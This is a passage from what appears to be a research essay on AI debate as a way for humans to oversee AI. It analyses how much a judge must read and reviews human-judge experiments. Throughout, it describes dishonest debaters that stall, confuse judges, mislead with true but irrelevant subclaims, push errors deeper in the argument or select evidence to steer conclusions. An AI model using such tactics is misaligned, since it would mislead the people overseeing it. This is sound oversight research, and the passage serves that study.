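A simple model, which doesn't come from the research on debate, illustrates how quickly the definitions could add up. Suppose every definition contains *b* terms that the judge doesn't know, each of those terms has a definition with *b* more unknown terms, and so on for *h* levels, until only familiar words are left. To understand a single term in the last claim, the judge has to read 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b^h* definitions. If *h* is 6, that is 127 definitions when *b* is 2 and 1,093 when *b* is 3.

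The size of the saving depends on whether *h* grows with *d*, the depth of the argument tree. If the vocabulary of a subject is six levels deep however long the argument is, the judge reads 127 definitions and the saving is still exponential. In a tree of depth 12 with three subclaims under each claim, the judge would read 37 claims and 127 definitions, or 164 items, instead of almost 800,000.

But if *h* grows at the same rate as *d*, the definitions soon outnumber the claims on the path, and the saving falls from about *q^d* to about (*q*/*b*)^*d*. The table shows this for *q* = 3, *b* = 2 and *h* = *d*, assuming that someone who read the whole tree would also read these definitions, but only once.

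| Depth | Definitions | Claims and definitions read on one path | Whole tree ÷ path, ignoring definitions | Whole tree ÷ path, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 | about 2 | about 1.4 |
| 6 | 127 | 146 | about 58 | about 8 |
| 12 | 8,191 | 8,228 | about 21,500 | about 98 |

The saving is still exponential, but it grows much more slowly. At one minute per item, the judge would need about 137 hours for the debate of depth 12, compared with 37 minutes for the claims alone. If *b* is as large as *q*, reading one path takes about half as long as reading the whole tree, however deep the tree is.

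These figures are probably too pessimistic for most subjects, because the model treats every term as new, while real definitions share terms. A mathematics textbook uses "set" and "function" on nearly every page, but the reader learns them only once. If no level has more than five different terms, a judge with *b* = 2 and *h* = 12 reads 57 definitions instead of 8,191, and each extra level adds only five. Definitions learned in one debate also carry over to later debates on the same subject, so the judge has less to read per debate.

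The judge may not need full definitions either. Alice could offer a one-line summary of "left adjoint", and the judge could accept it unless Bob objects, just as the judge accepted an undisputed count of primes. This would save a lot of reading if the summary is enough to decide the last claim. But a one-line summary of a difficult concept is likely to be ambiguous, so Bob may have to object often.

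How fast *h* grows is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies between subjects. In an established field, a longer argument mostly reuses the vocabulary of a shorter one, so *h* should grow slowly if at all. It might grow much faster if AI systems develop their own concepts, each defined in terms of earlier ones, and need more of them for harder questions.

The debaters could argue in plain words instead of difficult terms, but this would make the argument longer. If every claim has three subclaims, tripling the size of the tree adds only one round for the judge, but it gives Bob three times as many leaves to search. His own expert concepts may not help him find the mistake in such an argument.

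## Earlier claims the judge needs to place the last one

A leaf can be hard to judge even when its wording is plain. For example, nobody can tell whether "The remaining three weeks are enough" is true without knowing what the three weeks are for. That information is in the ancestor claims, which are on the path above the leaf. Premise 4 holds only if the judge can get what they need from the ancestors without much more effort in a large tree than in a small one.

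The judge needs hardly any of the earlier claims to place some leaves. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a complicated pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. The debate narrows to which version of a library the production system runs, and a person can check that without reading the rest of the change.

### Reading every round

Barnes and colleagues wrote a rule for leaves that need context. At the end of a debate, the judge receives one document containing every round. The judge should concentrate on the last round, which decides who wins the debate, and use the earlier ones to work out what its claims mean.

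Their character limits restrict how much the judge has to read. In each round, each debater has 250 characters for an argument, including the claim it supports, and another 250 for objections to the opponent's argument. That is at most 1,000 characters a round, or 5,000 over five rounds, which is a little over 800 words. At 240 words a minute, the judge can read this in three and a half minutes. The researchers allowed ten minutes for reading and deciding, which leaves more than six to think. Quotations from cross-examination can add a little to the reading.

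An argument in these debates has two to four claims. With four claims under every claim, deepening the tree from five levels to ten increases the number of leaves from 1,024 to over a million, but only doubles the judge's reading time, to about seven minutes. At around 14 rounds, reading alone would take the full ten minutes. Most people would probably need longer for text about unfamiliar physics.

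This estimate assumes that every round brings the debate closer to a leaf. Barnes and Christiano point out that a dishonest debater could keep asking the same question whenever it was their turn to choose the next topic, so the debate would never reach a claim the judge could understand. They therefore make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the topic. If neither is willing to, the debate ends. The penalty applies to honest debaters too, so it may also prevent some useful rounds.

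Debaters can save space by labelling a piece of text, for example as (3), and then writing (3) instead of repeating it. The judge can trust that the label leads to the original words, so nobody can misquote an earlier claim, but the judge still has to look up (3) and read it. The label also doesn't resolve ambiguity in those words. If "displacement" had two meanings in the original, the opponent still needs cross-examination to settle which one the debater meant.

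### Context that grows slowly, and context that doesn't

The judge can cover a million leaves in seven minutes because each round adds the same amount of text. Suppose every claim has three subclaims, and the judge also needs three pieces of background at each level, such as a date, a budget or an exception that the debaters agreed on. Over *d* levels, the judge then reads 1 + 6*d* items instead of 1 + 3*d*, which is about twice as much but still exponentially less than the whole tree.

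The exponential saving disappears if the judge has to read a fixed share of the tree's claims to make sense of the leaf. If that share is 1%, the debate can't reduce the reading by more than a factor of 100, however deep the tree is.

| Depth | Claims in the whole tree | Read with three extra items per level | Whole tree ÷ reading | Read with 1% of the tree | Whole tree ÷ reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
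| 6 | 1,093 | 37 | about 30 | about 30 | about 37 |
| 12 | 797,161 | 73 | about 10,900 | about 8,000 | about 100 |
| 18 | 581,130,733 | 109 | about 5.3 million | about 5.8 million | about 100 |

The judge can assess some claims without reading a share of the tree, even though they seem to require it. Suppose Alice says that clause 14 lets the supplier cancel and that nothing else in the contract overrides it. Working alone, the judge would have to read the whole contract to confirm this. But if another clause does override it, Bob can name that clause, and the judge has to read only those two clauses.

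Similarly, a statistical result that had a 1% chance of arising by luck is impressive if the researcher ran only one test. If they ran 200, luck alone would produce about two such results. If both debaters accept that number, the judge can use it without reading all 200 tests.

In both examples, the debaters reduce a large context to a short statement, and the judge relies on the opponent to object if the statement is wrong. This is harder when the judgement concerns the whole context. For example, the judge may have to read much of a contract to form any opinion on whether a clause goes against the contract's general purpose.

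### Writing each subclaim so that it stands alone

Li and colleagues remove the need for earlier claims by requiring every subclaim to be a complete question that a person can answer without knowing where it came from. A debater would have to write "Paper 17 is correct and supports the assumption that errors in reported income are random" instead of "Paper 17 supports it." This requirement is part of their definition of a breakdown, and they don't test whether debaters can always meet it.

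Their definition also makes each subclaim as long as the original question, so if the question includes a 2,000-page contract, a leaf that can be judged on its own may include the whole contract too.

Debaters make claims longer when they restate the context. If each level adds one condition as long as a bare claim, the leaf of a tree of depth 12 carries 12 conditions and is 13 times as long as the original claim. The extra length is worthwhile for a judge who reads only the leaf. But a judge who reads the whole path would read the same conditions repeatedly, and the total reading would rise from the equivalent of 37 bare claims to 271. Restatement therefore suits protocols like the one in UK AISI's safety case sketch, where a person decides only the final sub-problem. A judge who follows the debate from the top would have less to read with the single document of Barnes and colleagues.

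The debaters' 250-character arguments would have no room for restatement, because one claim and three conditions at 60 characters each would take up 240. The debater also chooses how to word the conditions, so the opponent has to check them as well as the claim.

### Judging through a window

Irving and colleagues considered a judge with a much shorter memory, who can understand only three consecutive statements at a time in a debate of 100. This judge goes through 98 overlapping windows (statements 1 to 3, 2 to 4, and so on). In theory, the judge can still settle every question in PSPACE, as long as the length of each statement is polynomial in the length of the question.

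In the prime-counting debate, for example, Alice's claim that there are seven primes from 0 to 15 fits in one window with her counts of four and three for the two halves, and the judge checks that they add up. The next window contains the count of three for 8 to 15 and the counts for that range's two halves. The judge can forget the seven by then, because whether there are three primes from 8 to 15 doesn't depend on any earlier claim.

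An amateur can check a game of Go the same way, by confirming that each move follows the rules and then looking at the final score. But each statement has to show the whole board, since "Black plays in the corner" isn't enough to tell whether the move is legal. Three consecutive boards are enough to enforce the basic *ko* rule, which forbids a player from restoring the position that existed before the opponent's last move.

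Some versions of Go forbid repeating *any* earlier position, so three boards are not enough to check for a repeat. The players could attach a record of all earlier positions to every board, which the theorem allows because the record still has polynomial length. But by move 100, the judge's window of three statements would contain almost 300 boards.

Irving and colleagues suspected that people would judge less well through a window, because it is a less natural way to follow a debate. Small errors would also add up. If a judge gets each window right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the judge would get all 98 right only 37% of the time. If a debater uses a word in one sense in statement 4 and in another in statement 80, no window contains both.

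A judge's limited attention may also change how the debaters behave. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debates mathematically, including the case where the judge can take in only limited information. They argue that even a very simple kind of debate can give debaters an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall to avoid losing.

### True subclaims that mislead together

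A leaf can be true and easy to understand but irrelevant. Suppose Bob argues that the traveller can afford Bali because flights cost 20% less than last year and hotels cost less than in Alaska. Both statements are true, but the flight alone costs more than the traveller has. If the rules make Alice dispute one of the subclaims, she loses whichever she picks.

Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of misleading implications. They address it by adding a question to every argument, asking which answer is better given everything in that round. Alice can take the debate to that question and explain that a discount doesn't make the flight affordable.

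This works only if the judge sees more than one subclaim. To decide whether Bob's conclusion follows, the judge needs the conclusion, all the subclaims and, in this case, the traveller's budget. Two or three subclaims add little reading, but with 99 the judge may have to read 100 claims for a single verdict.

Barnes and colleagues often saw dishonest debaters divide up the question in an unhelpful way, then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The honest side seemed to do worse when it could only attack this argument than when it put forward its own. The researchers therefore had both debaters write an argument at the same time and then object to each other's, so the judge reads two arguments in every round.

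In one of their practice debates, judging both arguments as wholes might have given a better verdict than following one of them. Beth Barnes played both sides of a question about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. The honest argument was that without friction it must, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest argument concluded that one jet goes further, using Bernoulli's principle, which in this setting implies that pressure is lower where water flows faster. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

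A judge who compared the two arguments might have preferred the simpler one, about perpetual motion. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this, because they thought a verdict on one very small claim was more likely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand. That hope is reasonable, but in this debate the judge would have had to give up the best evidence against the dishonest answer.

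### Evidence that has to be weighed together

Many conclusions rest on several pieces of weak evidence. Li and colleagues choose the rule for weighing that evidence before the debate starts, such as the majority rule for the 99 papers. But a majority rule gives a survey of 40 people the same weight as a survey of 40,000. Their protocol may also reject a correct breakdown because the breakdown is too hard to verify.

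Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point. Bob can then attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated her confidence in it. They wanted experiments before relying on this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

Barnes and Christiano explain that the judge can't simply reward the debater whose answer looks better. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Bob says 98% and Alice says 99.99%. Alice's figure will look better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score the debaters by a rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With a logarithmic rule, over 100 such claims, Alice would gain about 2 points relative to Bob on the 98 true ones and lose about 10.6 on the two false ones.

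Another difficulty is that probabilities can depend on each other. Suppose Bob knows that exactly one of Alice's subclaims, A and B, is false, but not which. If he gives each a probability of 50%, someone who treats them as independent will conclude that both are true with probability 25%. Barnes and Christiano have debaters answer each of Alice's questions on the assumption that her earlier answers are correct. Bob then says 50% for A and 0% for B. These probabilities state his position exactly, but a judge who rules on the 0% has to know that it assumes A is true. Correct probabilities can therefore make a leaf more dependent on earlier claims.

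Simulations with random steps are also hard to judge one step at a time. A simulated share price can plausibly rise by 1% in a day, but not on 250 trading days in a row. Irving and colleagues suggest that Bob could point to a measure that changes implausibly over the simulation, such as the number of days on which the price rose, but they doubt that such a measure always exists. Bob could also show a second plausible simulation with a very different result, but a dishonest debater could use the same move to discredit a reasonable simulation.

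### What an honest debater chooses to show

Even when every claim is true and the verdict is right, the debaters decide what the judge sees. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can choose evidence that proves it is unsafe but also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody had asked about.

Suppose the bridge has four cracked beams, any one of which proves it is unsafe, and one contractor maintains three of them. A debater who picks a cracked beam at random will show one of the contractor's 75% of the time, while a debater who wants to blame the contractor will always show one. Holland and colleagues analyse a search problem with the same proportions, in which a system always returns a correct answer, but its choice among the correct answers reveals something about an unrelated fact.

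The usual safeguards stop debaters from inventing evidence but leave them free to select it. When a document or image is too large for the judge, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it, provided they can't fake what they reveal. They compare a debate without such evidence to one about a coin toss, which is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

Holland and colleagues do have a remedy for debaters who shade their probabilities slightly in one direction. Bob can challenge a whole run of rounds, and the judge's side then tests whether the errors lean the same way. This catches a bias that no single leaf would reveal, but detecting a bias one tenth as large takes 100 times as many rounds. The test wouldn't help with the bridge, because the beam the debater shows really is cracked.

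How much this matters depends on how people use the debate. If the verdict is only a training signal for the answer "unsafe", the hint about maintenance may do little harm. It could do more harm if an engineer reads the transcript and decides whom to hold responsible. A judge who sees only the leaf is less exposed to such influence than one who reads every round, so extra context has a drawback besides the extra reading time.

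### Whether to trust the claims that nobody examined

Many of these remedies reduce how much the judge reads by having the judge accept claims without checking them. Barnes and colleagues make this an explicit rule. The judge assumes at least one debater is perfectly honest, and so treats as true any claim both debaters accept.

Debaters can prepare for this by cross-examining each other to get commitments in advance, which builds a pool of agreed claims. A debater who refuses to take a position on a claim shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later, because the opponent can quote the refusal. Irving and colleagues had already found in an image-guessing game that committing the liar to one false answer made lying harder. But a debater who commits early doesn't yet know which details will matter, and an honest one may commit to a careless answer.

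If every claim in a debate tree has three subclaims, a path of depth 12 leaves two subclaims unexamined at each level, or 24 in all. If each has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all 24 are true is only 29%. At 99% this rises to 79%, and at 99.9% to 98%. The debaters therefore have to be extremely reliable before the judge can rely on their agreement instead of reading the unexamined subclaims.

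In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski doubted that judges should trust debaters this much, and distinguished two kinds of honesty. A statement is *a-honest* if no single honest reply would make the judge stop believing it. It is *b-honest* if the judge would still believe it after an honest debate of many steps. If Alice proposes a route for a travelling salesman, a-honesty is enough, because one reply can point out a wrong distance. If she states the number of primes below 2^20, the judge needs b-honesty, because it can take 20 rounds to expose an error.

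Demski thought training could produce a-honesty gradually, starting from a slight advantage for true statements. B-honesty would be harder to produce, because the judge has reason to trust a claim only if the debaters would already argue honestly in every round that might follow. Until then, the debaters might learn to push their errors further down the tree instead of removing them.

Rohin Shah defended the judge's trust in undisputed claims by considering debaters who play perfectly. If one of Alice's claims were false, Bob would dispute it and win, so his silence is good evidence that the claim is true.

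Demski replied that Bob may not have to dispute any particular claim. For example, Alice says that 2 + 2 is 4 and gives an argument. Bob says it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When Alice asks which of her steps is wrong, Bob says he doesn't know, but one of them must be, and asks her to find the mistake in his argument instead. If he can keep extending his argument forever, the debate never reaches the mistake. Shah proposed making the debate follow both arguments, so that Bob can't avoid Alice's.

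A member of the team that wrote the debate rules argued in the discussion that debate would be useless without this trust. If a sizable fraction of the claims in a tree were false, most debates would end with a bad answer, and people would have to hold exponentially many debates to get a good answer. They added that judges don't have to believe either debater by default. When the debaters give different answers, the judge doesn't know whom to believe, and only agreement between them counts as evidence.

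In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Demski, writing as abramdemski, had already asked what instructions judges should follow. Paul Christiano answered that the judge's trust should depend on how much time is left. If the debate has run out of time, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters said. If there is time left and nobody has challenged any of the statements, the judge assumes that the debaters could have defended all of them.

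Barnes and colleagues gave judges a similar instruction in their earlier experiments, but were fairly sure it wasn't right. When a debate ends early because the debaters have conceded every objection, their judges assume that each objection would probably have succeeded. But a liar with a 10% chance of winning has reason to raise any objection with a better chance than that, and the honest side has reason to contest it only if that improves its own chances. The judge may therefore give a concession too much weight.

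They also acknowledged that at least one debater may not be honest. They argued that this doesn't change the best strategy, as long as an honest debater would beat a dishonest one under the judge's assumption. But they worried that during training, a judge who rewards only complete honesty may give debaters no reason to become *less* dishonest.

Shah's argument is sound for perfect debaters, but a judge can't tell from a transcript whether the debaters are good enough for it to apply. Evidence that they are has to come from outside the debate, for example from tests in which developers plant errors and see whether Bob finds them. Without that evidence, the judge reads less for premise 4 but relies more on premise 3. In the debate about factoring RSA-2048, Bob has to leave half of the numbers unchallenged in every round, and the judge can't learn anything from his silence about them because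 Bob doesn't know where the factor is.

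## Experiments with human judges

Premises 4 and 5 are partly claims about people. A judge has to understand the last claim without reading much of the surrounding argument and decide it correctly. The closest test of both is an experiment by Ought, a research organisation that studied whether a group can solve a hard problem when each person sees only a small part of it. Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues described the results in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020).

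### One step of an argument about a film review

An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert was at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false. Even if they thought it was false, they built an argument for it out of subclaims and quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which could only be quotes.

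Each judge saw one step of an argument, but not the review or the other steps. One judge might see the main claim with its subclaims and estimate how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another might see a single subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals and estimate how likely that subclaim was. An argument passed only if the judges accepted every step.

The 51 arguments came in three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, quotes supported the claim directly, and at depth 2, quotes supported subclaims, which supported the claim. The depth-2 versions averaged 4.2 steps. Ought collected 2,722 judgements, and at least four people judged each step in 49 of the arguments.

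| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 26 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 24 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 24 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the judges did, because Ought chose the rule for combining their answers after seeing the data, and chose a different rule for each depth. At depth 2, an argument failed if almost any judge gave any of its steps less than a 23% chance. This rule rejected nearly all the false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones.

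A more ordinary rule accepts a step if about three quarters of its judges think it is more likely right than wrong. Under that rule, judges accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones, so they were right about 57% of the time. They seldom agreed that a particular step was bad. Only 9 of the 25 arguments for false claims, and one of the 24 for true claims, contained a step that at least a quarter of the judges gave less than a 25% chance of being right.

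### Why the judges missed bad steps

Ought reviewed the nine false claims that the judges had accepted. In eight of them, the judges hadn't noticed that part of the claim had no supporting evidence. Eight also contained steps that were too complex.

In one argument, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. One subclaim was that the reviewer was excited that the film was spreading. The reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims mentioned being glad about the politics. The judges overlooked this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because no quote from the review stated the gap.

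Premise 1 fails here because the step looked small but still required careful reading. A debater who could write freely might have fixed this with one sentence. Ought suggested letting rebuttals include explanations, but hadn't tested this.

Another false claim was that a film features "a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Anyone who read the whole review would have realised that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But the clues were scattered through a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the rebuttal could be only 200 characters long. The judges therefore lacked context, a problem that premise 4 assumes does not arise.

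Context also mattered for the true claims that judges rejected. In half of the 12 cases, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. One review praised a film by describing at length the small humiliations its main character puts up with until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence in it gives much indication of the film's quality. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

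Debate needs a debater who can find the flaw, but the experiment did not test this because nobody chose a path. Instead, the judges covered every step, which took about 32 judgements per argument at depth 2, whereas one person could have read a 5,000-character review in three and a half minutes.

Choosing a path might help an honest debater. If half of the true arguments survive 4.2 steps, and the steps pass or fail independently, each step passes about 85% of the time. If Alice were honest and had to defend one step chosen at random, she would lose 15% of her debates instead of half. But Bob would pick the step that looks weakest, so she would probably lose more than 15%.

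According to Ought, adding a level didn't clearly change the judges' accuracy. They were right about 33 of 51 arguments at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2. Some of the depth-2 judges saw more text, up to 600 characters instead of 400. Other details may have affected the results too, since the same employee wrote each claim and the argument for it, and some participants judged several steps of one argument.

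### Physics problems

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a good understanding of the concepts.

In the early free-form debates, each statement could be up to 350 characters long, and online workers judged the transcripts. The researchers planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be for the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed. The researchers then brought in more capable judges, who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

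The main problem was that the honest debater couldn't keep the discussion on the flaw. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead of answering. Judges then had to keep track of which objections each side had answered. Giving a good judge an hour didn't make up for the failure of premise 3.

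Barnes and colleagues therefore switched to recursive debates, in which each round takes up one disputed claim from the round before. To be cautious, they let the dishonest debater choose which dispute to follow. These debates followed a single path, and they are the closest people have come to playing the game the theory describes.

The experiments don't show how often judges of recursive debates are right, because the researchers didn't measure accuracy. They had dropped the statistical comparison because they wanted honesty to have an advantage large enough for everyone involved to see. Instead, they held a few debates, looked for a way to cheat, changed the rules and tried again. This was a sensible way to find problems quickly, and it led to cross-examination.

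### A leaf that needs 99% confidence

By 2020, Barnes and Christiano were accepting only judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges were careful readers who didn't know much physics.

Even a careful judge would have struggled with some of the leaves. Barnes and Christiano published honest argument trees in which the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

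The threshold is so high because the logarithmic scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest one gives it 96%. Someone who thinks the claim is 97% likely to be true should expect the dishonest debater to score better. The honest debater has the better expected score only if that person's probability is above about 98.9%.

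Another tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 claims but had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of the other claims, because whoever wrote the argument hadn't considered which Wikipedia quotes would be available to support that claim. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on an iceberg. The conclusion was true, but this argument for it didn't end in claims the judge could decide. Whether premise 1 holds therefore depends on both the question and how well the honest debater plans the argument.

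### Stories the judge has not read

Most later experiments gave the debaters information that the judge didn't have. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters read the text, and each argued for a different answer, one right and one wrong, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The judge saw only their arguments and some quotes from the text.

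The first of these studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), involved almost no debate. Professional writers wrote one argument of up to 500 characters for each answer and chose up to three quotes to support it. The 194 judges had at most 90 seconds to look at the arguments and quotes and skim the story.

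Later that year, the team added a reply to each argument and allowed judges five minutes per decision. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the second paper, found that this format did not help the judges. Its 16 judges were the better-performing half of a group of 32.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters, many of them from New York University's debating team, replied to each other's arguments. The judge saw only short quotes from the story and decided when to end the debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models, which wrote up to 16 drafts of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive.

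Both later studies compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge can question a single adviser, who argues for an answer that is right half the time.

| Study | Length of debate | Correct with debate | Correct in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | One argument per side | 71.7% | 73.3% with quotes but no arguments; 68.0% with only the story to skim |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | One argument and one reply per side | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotes but no arguments |
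| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | 2.7 rounds on average | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 3 rounds | 88% | 78% with consultancy; 60% with only the question |

The first row covers about half of the questions. For these, most people who skimmed the story had chosen the wrong answer, and most people who read all of it had picked that answer as the most tempting wrong option. The pattern was the same for the rest of the questions.

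In the first two studies, judges were helped by quotes but not by arguments. Quotes also saved a little time. The median judge took 69 seconds with only the story, 54 with quotes, and 57 with quotes and arguments. The arguments may even have distracted judges, since they were slightly more likely to choose an answer if the argument for it was longer. Of the 91 people who answered a survey, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

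In the second study, replies to the arguments did not make the better judges more accurate. In a pilot, these judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the first arguments and another 56 seconds on the replies. In the main study, they were right 72.8% of the time before the replies and 72.2% after. The replies should have helped if the problem was that nobody had challenged the arguments. Poor writing doesn't explain the result either, because reviewers gave the arguments and replies an average of more than 7 out of 10.

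The later studies don't really contradict this, because they tested something different. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the best quotes and can skim the story. The consultancy comparison tests whether an opponent helps a judge who has to rely on an adviser who may be lying. In both studies, adding an opponent raised judges' accuracy by about ten percentage points. This comparison is more relevant to supervising AI systems, but some of the benefit may come from the opponent's quotes rather than the exchange of arguments.

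### How much the judges read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* has the best data on effort. Its 154 debates between people took 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, in which the judge hears from only one adviser. Debaters quoted 3.5% of the story, while consultants quoted 5.8%. The difference makes sense because a judge has little reason to believe a lone adviser without quotes, but can accept a claim that an opponent who knows the story doesn't dispute.

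Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, a fifth of the length of a typical story. At 240 words a minute, a judge would need about four minutes to read the session and 21 to read the story, though the judge also had to write questions and wait for answers. This fivefold saving in reading does not show how the saving would change with a longer text, since a novel might need the same 1,000 words of debate or many times more.

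The study also scored judges at the end of each session on the probability they gave the right answer, and subtracted 0.05 points for every extra round. A judge who said "50%" and stopped immediately would score −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so with this deduction judges did slightly better on average than that baseline in debates and worse in consultancies.

With language models as debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates between copies of GPT-4 and 80% of the time after GPT-4 consultancies. The models quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and often repeated themselves. When arguing for the wrong answer, GPT-4 consultants fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

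By 2024, better debaters had changed this. Khan and colleagues limited both debates and consultancies to 900 words, so judges had about the same amount to read in each, and they were still ten percentage points more accurate with debate. In earlier research, people who had read the whole story got 89% of similar questions right. Judges of debates came close to that after reading less than a fifth as much, although Khan and colleagues had removed the most ambiguous questions and expected readers of the full story to score above 89% on the rest. The 21 judges who passed the screening had trained for the task, and the study used more than 1,000 hours of paid judging time.

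### Why judges of debates were wrong

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the researchers noted why the judge was wrong in each debate the judge got wrong, often finding more than one reason. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, which is close to a failure of premise 3. The debaters were experienced and had the whole story in front of them, which was only 5,000 words long.

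In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, which is a failure of premise 5. A quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either side could answer the other. The study suggests making judges wait for at least one more round, which would be easy but would add to their effort. Only 4% of the wrong verdicts involved a debate that even an attentive judge would find confusing. That is encouraging for premise 4, but the judges always had the full transcript, so they never had to decide a claim out of context.

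Judges' accuracy varied a lot. The two best judged 36 debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. But judges were overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. If people are equally overconfident about small claims, a judge who reports 99% confidence in a leaf may be far less accurate than the physics trees require. A single small claim may be easier to judge than a whole question about a story, but nobody checked this.

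### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge who has never read a story has no reason to prefer either answer to a question about it. Two more recent studies instead chose questions on which people may already have a view.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Over 448 debates, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, a modest gain of about seven points. Over 448 consultancies, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, and judges tended to become more confident whether or not they were right.

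In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The judge therefore read up to 600 words, which takes about two and a half minutes. Each person judged only one debate, and the five experiments had 507 participants in total.

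Of the 92 people in the main experiment, 41.3% were right before the debate and 57.6% were right after it. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The gain of 16 points is probably too high an estimate, because this group happened to start well below chance. Two other experiments showed people a debate and asked them the same question before and after it, then held a group discussion. The debate raised accuracy by 11 points in one and 4 in the other, and neither gain was statistically significant. Across all three groups, 48% of the 324 people were right before the debate and 59% after. The improvement is worthwhile, but about two in five judges still gave the wrong answer after hearing both sides.

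One reason may be that the judges in these debates had no source to check. In the QuALITY debates, a dispute could end with a quote that the judge knew was genuine. In one of the debates about supersonic aircraft, the honest debater said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the dishonest one said that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic airliner. Both claims are short and easy to understand, so premise 4 holds, but a judge who had never heard of Concorde could only guess which debater was making things up. The tasks differ in too many other ways for the gap between 59% and 88% to show how much a checkable source helps.

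Asking several judges didn't help much. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote, which was right 62.5% of the time. That is close to the 63% expected from three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy to 65.3%. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but it can't make judges reliable if they are barely better than chance. Filtering by confidence helped more, although judges who were at least 85% confident were still right only 75% of the time.

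Another experiment is relevant to whether one part of an argument is evidence about the rest. People read a debate on one question, then answered a different question about the same topic. For example, someone who learned from a debate that the United States had restricted supersonic passenger flights might infer that such flights existed, and so answer a question about an air crash correctly. People answered the new question correctly 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people who answered the debated question. But with 89 participants, that rate wasn't significantly better than guessing, and the questions were chosen so that one general belief would suggest the answer to all of them. In a large argument tree, the truth of one leaf is usually much weaker evidence about the others.

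### Depth and effort

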